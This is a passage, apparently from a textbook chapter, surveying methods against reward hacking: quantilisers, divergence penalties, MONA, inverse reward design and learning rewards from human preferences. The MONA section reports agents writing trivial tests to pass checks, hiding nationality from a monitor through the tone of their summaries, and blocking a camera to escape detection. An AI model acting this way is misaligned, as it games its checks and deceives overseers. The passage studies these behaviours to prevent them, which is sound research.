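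Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, proposed in 2016, limits how a plan is chosen instead of how long training lasts. It starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those human players tend to follow, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which does 100 units of damage that the proxy ignores. Picking a plan at random does 0.1 units of damage on average. A maximiser does 100 units if the damaging plan has the highest proxy reward. A quantiliser with q = 10% picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest proxy reward, so it picks the damaging one at most 1% of the time and does at most 1 unit of damage on average.

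In general, the expected damage is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, because no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. The designer doesn't have to know which plans are dangerous or why. However, the base distribution has to be quite safe already. If 50 of the 1,000 plans were damaging, the same quantiliser might pick one of them half the time.

A smaller q gives plans that score higher on the proxy, but it weakens the guarantee. At q = 0.1%, the quantiliser in this example is a maximiser.

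### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. The agent maximises

proxy reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is a policy the developer trusts and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies each option's original probability by e^(proxy/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The penalty that Zhao and colleagues used to keep a model near its usual character is a relative of this method.

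Suppose the trusted boat idles 10% of the time, circles 1% and races 89%. With the original proxy, which gives 4 for circling and 2 for racing, the penalty has these effects:

| λ | Circles | Races | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 89% | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 3% | 93% | 1.98 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 8% | 91% | 2.12 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 2.76 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% | 3.94 | 0.06 |

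A strong penalty makes the boat slightly better than the trusted policy, and a weak one lets it go to the lagoon. The designer sees only the proxy values, which increase with each row down the table, so the designer can't tell that λ = 2 was the best of these settings.

Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting optimisation can help even when the reward contains very little information about the designer's goal. Their first result is that a capable agent does catastrophically badly under such a reward if nothing limits it. Their second, which they call Goldilocks' law, adds a KL penalty that pulls the agent towards the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. If some of these policies are in fact better than others, then for any limit on information above zero, there is a proxy within that limit and a penalty strength for which the agent does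 better than it could by acting without any knowledge.

The theorem doesn't show how to find that strength, and the improvement could be tiny. It also guarantees only that some proxy will work, which may not be the designer's. For example, if the boat's starting policy splits its time equally between idling, circling and racing, its true reward starts at 0.67 and every value of λ lowers it.

For a single choice, the first small amount of optimisation pressure raises true reward if the proxy and true reward are positively correlated over the starting policy's behaviour. The correlation is positive when the boat mostly races, but zero when it picks each of the three options equally often. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as having this positive correlation, so light pressure on it should help in a case like the boat's. How much pressure is too much still depends on the true reward.

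### Penalising where the agent ends up

A KL penalty on each action can miss a large change that builds up over many actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in the glucose simulator that Pan and colleagues used, but they reverse the roles of the rewards, so the true reward is now the patient's health and the proxy puts weight on saving insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step. Its actions stayed close to the trusted ones, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

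They prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They therefore penalise the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, which includes the glucose levels the patient reaches. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the average under the new policy of

(new frequency / trusted frequency) − 1.

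χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent does something the trusted policy rarely did. In the example with 1,000 plans, the 10% quantiliser has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the trusted policy and a χ² divergence of 9. Another policy with the same KL divergence could pick the damaging plan 43% of the time, while one with the same χ² divergence could pick it only about 10% of the time. The quantiliser picks it 1% of the time.

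The χ² penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. If the proxy has risen by more than √((1 − r²)χ²) standard deviations, the true reward must have improved. With r = 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations, while r = 0.4 requires about 0.92. The designer has to estimate r without seeing the true reward, and the guarantee covers only behaviour that the trusted policy sometimes shows. There may also be no policy that passes the test.

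Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a second network, trained to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the trusted policy's. They compared the penalties in several environments where optimising the proxy without constraint gives poor results. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
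|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic and glucose environments, the occupancy penalty achieved around 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the COVID environment it achieved only 11%, because much better policies existed but were far from the trusted one. For a language model that gives a single response, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. In that setting, the χ² penalty scored slightly higher than the usual KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81), and the starting model scored 16.37.

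These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the team used the true reward to pick the best of several strengths. A designer would have to choose the strength without it. The χ² occupancy penalty should make this easier, since it worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested this method against a more pessimistic one. Their agent maximises its return under the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting objective is again the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ² divergence, but the penalty is smaller for a policy that has gained a lot of proxy reward. They report better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments, though their agent had an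 advantage because it trains on this measure. They also report higher and steadier average rewards over a large range of correlations, which is stronger evidence.

Both methods guarantee an improvement in true reward when the proxy's rise exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), but the newer bound guarantees a larger improvement beyond that point. For example, with r = 0.8, a χ² divergence of 1.5 and a proxy rise of 1 standard deviation, the guaranteed improvement is 0.38 standard deviations instead of 0.33. Liu and colleagues also offer a version for designers who know which features matter but not their weights. It shows which combination of weights would hurt the policy most, so the designer can check whether that combination is plausible.

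### Cutting off long-range credit

A penalty on distance doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from useful ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add in *MONA* (2025) that designers can hardly tune such a penalty if they can't detect reward hacking. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, restricts what the agent can learn from the consequences of its actions.

An ordinary agent learns to value an action for all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. MONA deliberately blocks the long-range credit that RUDDER and eligibility traces provide.

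RUDDER gave the boat 2 points for turning into the lagoon. Under MONA, the reward for that turn depends on the overseer's approval, and an overseer who wants the boat to race will give it little. But a boat that is already beside a target will still hit it for the immediate points. MONA is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough on its own.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The team told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested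 only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received the same rewards for each step but wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The team built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

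The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without this change. In one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor's penalty probably did not cause this behaviour.

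The third setting was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The designer wanted one box in the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead used a box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in, while the MONA agent pushed in one. A further test started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced this behaviour with the intended one. Steering exploration away from the trick could not explain this change, because the agent already knew the trick.

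The overseer's estimates in the gridworld came from a policy that already did the task properly. Adding noise to those estimates meant the agent had to plan over more steps to finish the task reliably, which made it more likely to block the camera.

The overseer must also judge actions without using their results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision based on each summary, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent soon learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

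MONA also doesn't stop a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer therefore has to keep steps small enough to evaluate. The agent may also stumble on the first part of a longer hack if that part earns reward by itself.

How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval equals the future return that a perfect policy would get, the MONA agent is also perfect, for the same reason that an ideal shaping potential lets an agent act perfectly while looking only one move ahead. If the approval equals the future return that a human expert would get, the agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward, but it gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised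 against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

The MONA paper's example of what the method would give up is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The reward for winning at Go is correct, so an agent that avoided such moves would play worse without being any safer.

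## Can an agent infer the goal from the reward it was given?

In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the goal. It also needs a description of the settings the designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, which helps it work out which parts of that evidence to rely on. Designers often have this description already, whereas penalising an agent for leaving a trusted policy requires having such a policy, and MONA requires an overseer who can judge each step.

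Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the idea with an engineer called Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and grass, and her reward produces the behaviour she wants on test maps that contain both. But she never thought of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight into any lava it meets. A robot that knows the test maps had no lava can consider that a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have passed the same tests.

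### From the proxy back to the true reward

The method starts with the designer's problem. Alice has a true reward in mind but can't write it down exactly. She picks a proxy, hoping that an agent that optimises it in the training setting will earn a high true reward there. In the optimal reward problem the agent has limited abilities, but here it is the designer who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to pick a proxy the better its results are in training:

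P(proxy | true reward) = e^(βV) / Z

V is the average true return an agent gets in the training setting when it optimises the proxy. β describes how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks one of the best proxies. Z is the sum of e^(βV) over all the proxies she could have picked, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

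The agent uses Bayes' rule to reverse this formula. It gives each possible true reward a prior probability, multiplies that by the probability that a designer with that goal would have picked this proxy, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, one of 8 steps on dirt and one of 5 steps that crosses three cells of grass. Each step carries a penalty of 1. Alice's proxy adds a penalty of 2 for each cell of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. For simplicity, we assume that the true penalty for a cell of grass is either 2 or 0, and that Alice could only have written a reward with one of those two penalties.

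| True cost of grass | True return on dirt | True return over grass | Chance that Alice writes her proxy (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | −11 | 95% |
| 0 | −8 | −5 | 5% |

If both costs were equally likely beforehand, the robot is now 95% sure that Alice wants it to avoid grass. With β = 0.1, it would be only 57% sure.

The dirt route is worth −8 in both rows, so the robot would learn nothing without Z, which accounts for the alternatives. If grass carried no penalty, Alice would have passed up a route worth 3 more, which a competent designer seldom does.

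The map has no lava, so the true penalty for lava affects neither V nor Z. Every possible penalty therefore stays as likely as it was before, even though Alice's proxy sets it to zero.

Z is also what makes the method expensive. To calculate it, the agent has to work out how it would behave under every proxy the designer could have written, and each of these is a planning problem of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations:

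- **Sampling proxies.** The agent solves the training setting for a limited number of proxies and adds up the results. Including the candidate true reward among them helped.
- **Summing over routes.** The agent replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the routes it could take in training. This turns the problem into learning from demonstrations. The agent works out how it would behave under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

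### Should the robot cross the lava?

After this inference the robot still has to choose a route. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and a 6-step path crosses one cell of lava while a 10-step path avoids it. There was no lava in training, so lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are still equally likely.

| True weight of lava | Return if it crosses | Return if it goes round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
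| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |

A literal robot uses the proxy's weight of 0 and crosses, because crossing returns −6 and going round returns −10. A robot that maximises its average return also crosses, because the three weights average zero, so inferring the goal does not change its choice. It would go round only if its prior made unfamiliar things more harmful than useful on average, for example with weights of −30, 0 and +10.

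Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of possible true rewards, finds each route's lowest return across the sample, and takes the route whose lowest return is highest. Here it goes round the unknown cell, because the lowest return is −10 going round and −16 going through. But if the cell was worth +10, going round gives a return 14 lower than going through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava in this way would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

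The worst case also depends on where each possible reward's zero point is set. Adding 20 to both returns in the table's first row doesn't change the robot's preferences under any possible reward, because going round still beats crossing by 6 in that row. But the lowest return for crossing is now −6, while the lowest for going round is still −10, so the robot walks into the lava.

To prevent this, the robot has to measure every return against some reference. The team compared three: the value of the starting state, the average behaviour in training, and the other routes available under the same reward. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is when the reference is the starting state, and to try something familiar when it is training behaviour. Training behaviour worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually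 find a familiar kind of route. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use another reference, the best return the agent could have earned under each possible reward. Their agent minimises the most it could lose relative to that return. In the lava example, crossing loses at most 6 and going round loses at most 14, so an agent that must commit to one path crosses. It would go round only if the penalty for lava might exceed 18. Both agents plan for the worst, but only this one counts a missed pot of gold as a loss, so a designer who wants a cautious robot has to specify which kind of caution.

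The method also shows when the evidence is too weak. Here, the best the agent can guarantee is a loss of at most 6. If the designer can't accept a loss of 6, no path is good enough, and the agent needs to learn more about the reward before it acts.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They ran four versions:

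| Version | What the reward is based on | Why lava is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A label for each terrain, including lava | Training never tested the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree throughout training | One sensor reads lava as grass, the other as the target |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements of each cell, combined in a linear formula | The formula gives lava an arbitrary score |
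| Classifier | The same 50 measurements, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier may sort lava as the target |

In the last two versions, the designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgot that lava might exist. For the raw observations, the team fitted the formula to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.

The experiments measured how often the robot entered lava. In the first two versions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered it less often than the robot that took its reward literally. The results with raw observations were much the same, although the robot had no label for lava. Many reward formulas fitted the familiar terrain equally well, and some gave lava a low score, so the robot that planned for the worst case avoided it.

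The classifier version was much harder for every method. If each of five lava cells on a map has a one in three chance of passing for the target, the chance that at least one will is 87%. The robot's inference also had to use terrain the classifier had already sorted, which hid much of the uncertainty.

In a preliminary comparison, the biggest improvement came from finding the worst case separately for each step instead of once for the whole route. Finding it once requires a single sampled reward that penalises every unfamiliar terrain. If there are three such terrains and 50 samples, and each sample has a 10% chance of penalising any given terrain, each terrain will almost certainly be penalised by at least one sample. The chance that any of the 50 samples penalises all three is only about 5%.

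The Lavaland test favours caution because the only unfamiliar thing on the maps was harmful, and the team measured how often the robot entered it, not how much it gave up by taking longer routes. The team also chose the proxies itself, at random in the first two versions, so the experiments don't show whether human designers make the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

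Interpreting a reward carefully can't add information that the designer never supplied. Marklund and colleagues prove that if an agent builds its reward from a message of k bits, that reward contains at most k bits of information about the true reward. The robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava without learning anything about it, and it needs more evidence to do better.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training map. Suppose Alice is choosing a penalty for grass, and each step still carries a penalty of 1. On one map she wants the robot to walk 3 extra steps to avoid 2 cells of grass, which requires a grass penalty above 1.5. On another she wants it to cross 4 cells of grass instead of walking 10 extra steps, which requires a penalty below 2.5. If she writes a single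 reward for both maps, the penalty must be between 1.5 and 2.5. With separate rewards, she can use 5 for the first map and 1 for the second.

Neither penalty works on both maps, nor does their average of 3. But the agent looks at the behaviour that each reward produces on its own map. Only a true penalty between 1.5 and 2.5 makes both behaviours best. In the formula, the agent multiplies the probabilities for the two maps.

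Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to write rewards for a grid world and another 60 to write them for a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a person and a vase. Participants saw the route the robot should take and adjusted sliders until the robot followed it. Writing a separate reward for each map took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the maps, and people's ratings for ease of use were 84.6% higher. On new maps, the regret was 69.8% lower. Some of this improvement could have come from the inference rather than the separate rewards, so the team also applied the inference to the single rewards. This improved them, but separate rewards still did better.

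The benefit was smaller in follow-up studies with a wider range of maps, where writing separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. They made little difference when each map had only two kinds, because a single reward for all the maps was easy to write. They also made little difference when each map had all five, because each separate reward was as hard to write as a single one. Participants had an easier job than real designers, who have to decide for themselves what the robot should do.

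An agent can infer from a finished reward which behaviour the designer considers best, but little about how she ranks the rest. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks about these other options. The paper's example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice tests it on a list where the best choice is a $7 non-stop daytime flight, and she adjusts the reward until the program picks it. The test doesn't make her think about overnight flights, so the program later buys her a cheap one. Inverse reward design can't determine whether she minds, because the $7 flight was best either way. So the agent asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her first choice, but when she chooses the second reward, the agent learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

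Pairwise comparisons can give an agent much more information than a final choice. If a perfect designer picks the best of ten rewards, the agent gets one of ten possible answers, or 3.3 bits. The agent gets 21.8 bits if she compares the rewards in pairs until it knows their full order, because ten rewards can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method with 100 flights and on a 10 by 10 grid. After as few as five small questions, it gave better results on new problems than the one-shot method, even when the agent picked the questions at random. Choosing the most informative questions helped further. However, the designers were simulated with the same formula that the agent used to interpret their answers. The method also doesn't solve the lava problem, because the agent can't learn the value of lava from questions about a map without lava.

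To learn how the designer feels about a hazard the reward overlooked, such as lava, the agent has to show the designer a setting that contains it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the agent proposed new test settings where it expected the designer's answer to be most informative. In a simplified driving task, 14 robotics experts used the method to revise their rewards. The resulting cars broke fewer rules than when the experts worked on random traffic situations or on the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward led to a crash. But the agent can propose only situations its simulator can produce, so someone still has to think of a hazard like lava and include it in the simulator.

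An agent that can ask questions later doesn't need to settle everything about its goal before it starts. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, point out that a household robot shouldn't have to learn how its owner likes the walls painted before it bakes a cake. They suggest penalising an action by how much it reduces what the robot could still achieve under the other possible rewards. The robot can then begin an ambitious plan and pause to ask just before a step that it can't undo. It doesn't have to give up the chance of a large reward, as it would if it planned for the worst case.

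### If the reward never worked

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy reward produces good behaviour in the setting it was written for. This assumption fits cases where the reward fails only in new settings. If the reward was already wrong in its original setting, the same inference can make the agent more confident in the mistake.

Suppose the true reward in CoastRunners is either race progress alone or race progress plus target points. The designer could have written either, and she wrote the one with target points. Suppose also that she wrote it for a course that includes the lagoon, where an agent that optimises it will circle. With β = 1, a designer would write this reward 12% of the time if she cared only about progress and 88% of the time if she also cared about target points. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the agent would assign an 88% probability to the designer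 wanting it to circle.

Now suppose the boat is told that the designer pictured a course without a lagoon. Both rewards lead to racing on that course, so her choice between them is uninformative. Circling is then worth 0 at worst and racing is worth 2, so a boat that plans for the worst case races. The reward is the same as before, so the outcome depends on whether the boat has this information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the training setting as the one where the designer believes the agent will work, so their theory allows for this case. But the OpenAI team trained their agent on the real game, which has the lagoon. To give the agent this information, they would have had to notice that they were picturing a different course.

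A reward often fails in the setting it is meant for, even in a tiny world like Hungry Thirsty. If an agent there assumed that its expert-written reward worked with food and water in opposite corners, it would be wrong more than half the time.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, make the more radical objection that there may be no single true reward to infer if the designer and the agent have different beliefs about the world. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has confused the two, so any reward that looks right to her will make the robot press the unsafe switch. They conclude that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design.

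This conclusion is too strong. The robot in the example can't act after pressing a switch, and Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to actions, so the designer can only reward one press or the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attach rewards to states, and a reward of 1 for reaching the safe state would look right to the designer and also make the robot press the correct switch. But the example identifies a real danger, because an agent that believed the designer understood the switches would infer that she wanted the unsafe state.

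An alternative is for the agent to infer which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid, and to ask her when it is unsure. These expectations still make sense when her beliefs about the world are wrong. If the agent can't meet them, it should recognise this instead of maximising the reward anyway.

### If the true reward isn't on the list

Bayesian inference can only choose among the rewards that the agent considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, and warn that these could fail in Lavaland if the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. If red lava is worth −10 and green grass −2, a yellow target, which is red plus green, must be worth −12. No linear reward based on these colours can penalise both lava and grass while favouring the target.

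More evidence doesn't help if the true reward isn't among those the agent considers. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case in which the true reward included interactions between features but the agent considered only linear rewards. As it asked the designer more questions, the agent became confident but still performed badly on new problems. When they let it consider rewards with interactions, it could learn the right one, even though its questions were still about simple linear rewards.

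The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues has the same trade-off. Its general version guards against every reward with the assumed correlation to the proxy, including implausible ones, which can make the agent too cautious. The version that uses information about which features matter guards against fewer rewards. But it lost much of its advantage when tested on rewards that used features absent from training, while the general version was hardly affected.

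A wrong model of the designer can do similar damage. The formula with β describes someone who makes random mistakes, and makes worse mistakes less often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Suppose a method that learns from her words gives toast a probability of about 99%, cake 0.001% and boiled cabbage 1%, while a method that learns from her choices swaps the figures for toast and cake. If the agent multiplies these probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires, it becomes 83% sure that Alice wants cabbage.

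One proposal is that the agent should become less certain when two sources of information about the reward conflict. It would treat toast, cake and compromises between them as all reasonably likely, and then ask Alice. This makes the agent less decisive, and if both sources contain the same mistake, they won't conflict over it, so the agent gets no warning.

### Larger agents and language models

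These methods can also be impractical, because the agent has to know how it would behave under many different rewards. On a small grid this takes very little computing. He and Dragan's method makes a separate plan for each possible reward in each candidate traffic situation, so 1,000 rewards and 100 situations would need 100,000 plans. They describe using plain reinforcement learning for each plan as intractable. Mindermann and colleagues saved time by working out the behaviour for 100 rewards in advance, but for a large neural network, even that could mean 100 training runs.

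Researchers have published few applications of inverse reward design since 2024, and apparently none to language models. One likely reason is the amount of computation it requires. Another is that Alice's robot still has its written reward when it meets lava and can reconsider what that reward means, whereas a language model's reward is usually used only in training. A developer would have to reinterpret the grader before or during training, which would require predicting how a model would behave if trained on each of many other graders.

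Recent work uses other evidence about the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also starts from a reward that a person wrote, but corrects it with people's preferences. People compare the behaviour this reward produces with that of a reference policy, and the method then changes the reward only where it was too high. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) infers a range of objectives that a language model might be pursuing from its behaviour, not from the reward its developers gave it. The result therefore describes what training produced, which may not be what anyone intended.

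Worst-case planning has carried over more directly to language models. Developers can train several reward models instead of one and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to do this: using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three reward models give one answer 9, 9 and 0 and another answer 5 each, the average favours the first answer by 6 to 5, while the lowest score favours the second by 5 to 0. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

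Alice's robot is uncertain about lava because it takes into account that her maps had none. By contrast, these ensembles register uncertainty only where their reward models disagree, and the models may all make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their errors, partly because they all started from the same language model. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting model and had a lower worst-case return than their own method.

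## Can the reward be learned from people, and does it hold up when optimised?

Alice's robot had a written reward to interpret, but for a task like scrambling an egg, it is hard to write even a roughly suitable one. People can still demonstrate the task or recognise a good result, and an algorithm can learn a reward from either. The designer then doesn't need to find the right formula, but the learned reward is still a proxy. It can be wrong where people made mistakes, where the algorithm drew the wrong inference from the evidence, or where it had too little data.

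### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000, looks for a reward that would explain demonstrated behaviour. This reverses the usual problem of finding the behaviour that earns the most reward.

Suppose a cyclist can ride to work in 24 minutes by road or 30 minutes along a canal, and she takes the canal nine days out of ten. Algorithms that infer rewards from choices commonly assume, as inverse reward design does about designers, that she picks each route with probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is now the route's value to her and β is again her reliability. The canal must then be worth ln(9)/β more to her than the road. If β is 1 and each minute of riding lowers a route's value by 0.2, the difference of 2.2 is equivalent to 11 minutes. Since the canal also takes 6 minutes longer, she must value its peace and quiet at 17 minutes.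 If β is 2, the same rides imply only 11.5 minutes, so the estimate depends on how reliable the algorithm assumes she is.

Some tasks are also too hard to demonstrate. Few people could control every joint of a robot whose body is nothing like their own, but most can see whether it has done a backflip.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare clips of an agent's behaviour. Other researchers had already learned rewards from ratings and rankings, mostly in simpler settings. This paper made the approach work with deep neural networks, and developers later adapted it for language models. Three processes run at the same time:

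1. The agent acts, and trains on the current reward model.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.
3. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

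P(A preferred to B) = e^(R(A)) / (e^(R(A)) + e^(R(B))).

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 0 to a clip of a boat racing and 1 to a clip of it circling for targets. It then predicts a 27% chance that a person will choose racing. If the person does choose racing, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.3. The training algorithm reduces this loss by raising the score for racing and lowering the score for circling. Once racing scores 2 more than circling, the predicted chance that the person chooses racing is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

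People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Otherwise, one wrong answer about two clips whose rewards differ by 10 would produce a loss of 10, and the algorithm might distort the whole reward model to fit it. The assumption reduces that loss to about 3.

With 700 human comparisons, agents did nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained with a comparable algorithm on the game's own score. An agent exploring at random seldom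 overtakes another car, but people preferred clips in which the agent came closer to overtaking, and their preferences worked like a shaping reward.

### An agent that stays unsure

Both methods usually produce a single estimate of the reward, which the agent then maximises. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps track of its uncertainty about the reward. They describe a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows it down by observing what the person does.

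In the earlier lava example, with three equally likely values for the unknown cell, the best average return was −6. If the robot can ask a person for the value first, it goes round in the worst case, for a return of −10, and crosses in the other two, for returns of −6 and +4. The average is then −4, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the return by less than 2. The robot's uncertainty makes people's answers valuable to it, so it has a reason to consult them without a separate rule.

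The game also changes how the person should behave. Someone who likes two places might normally walk to the nearer one and stay there, so a robot watching her would never learn about the other. If she knows the robot is learning, she can visit both.

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of this game, in which the person can only compare clips. But their agent maximises the average of several reward models and doesn't become more cautious when the models disagree. The method uses the disagreement only to choose which clips to show people, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

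### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even unlimited data may not identify a single reward. Every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero, so a reward of zero is consistent with any demonstration. Potential-based shaping creates a less trivial ambiguity. It changes the reward but not the best policy, so an algorithm given only that policy can't determine whether the reward includes shaping.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out in 2022 which rewards can't be told apart using different kinds of data. This ambiguity is often harmless while the environment stays the same, because the rewards that fit the data may all favour the same behaviour, but it can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a person always presses a button that makes coffee. A reward for pressing the button and a reward for having coffee fit her behaviour equally well. If the machine breaks, a robot rewarded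 for pressing the button will keep pressing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that the problem is worse if people may be irrational in unknown ways. Behaviour depends on what someone wants and on how they choose, and an observer sees only the result. The cyclist's rides fit all of these explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A quiet ride | She picks the route she likes best |
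| A busy road | She picks the route she likes least |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |

The second explanation is absurd, but no number of extra rides can rule it out. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the absurd ones can be about as simple as the sensible one. The algorithm therefore needs an assumption about how people make choices. The formula with β is one such assumption, but it treats all mistakes as random.

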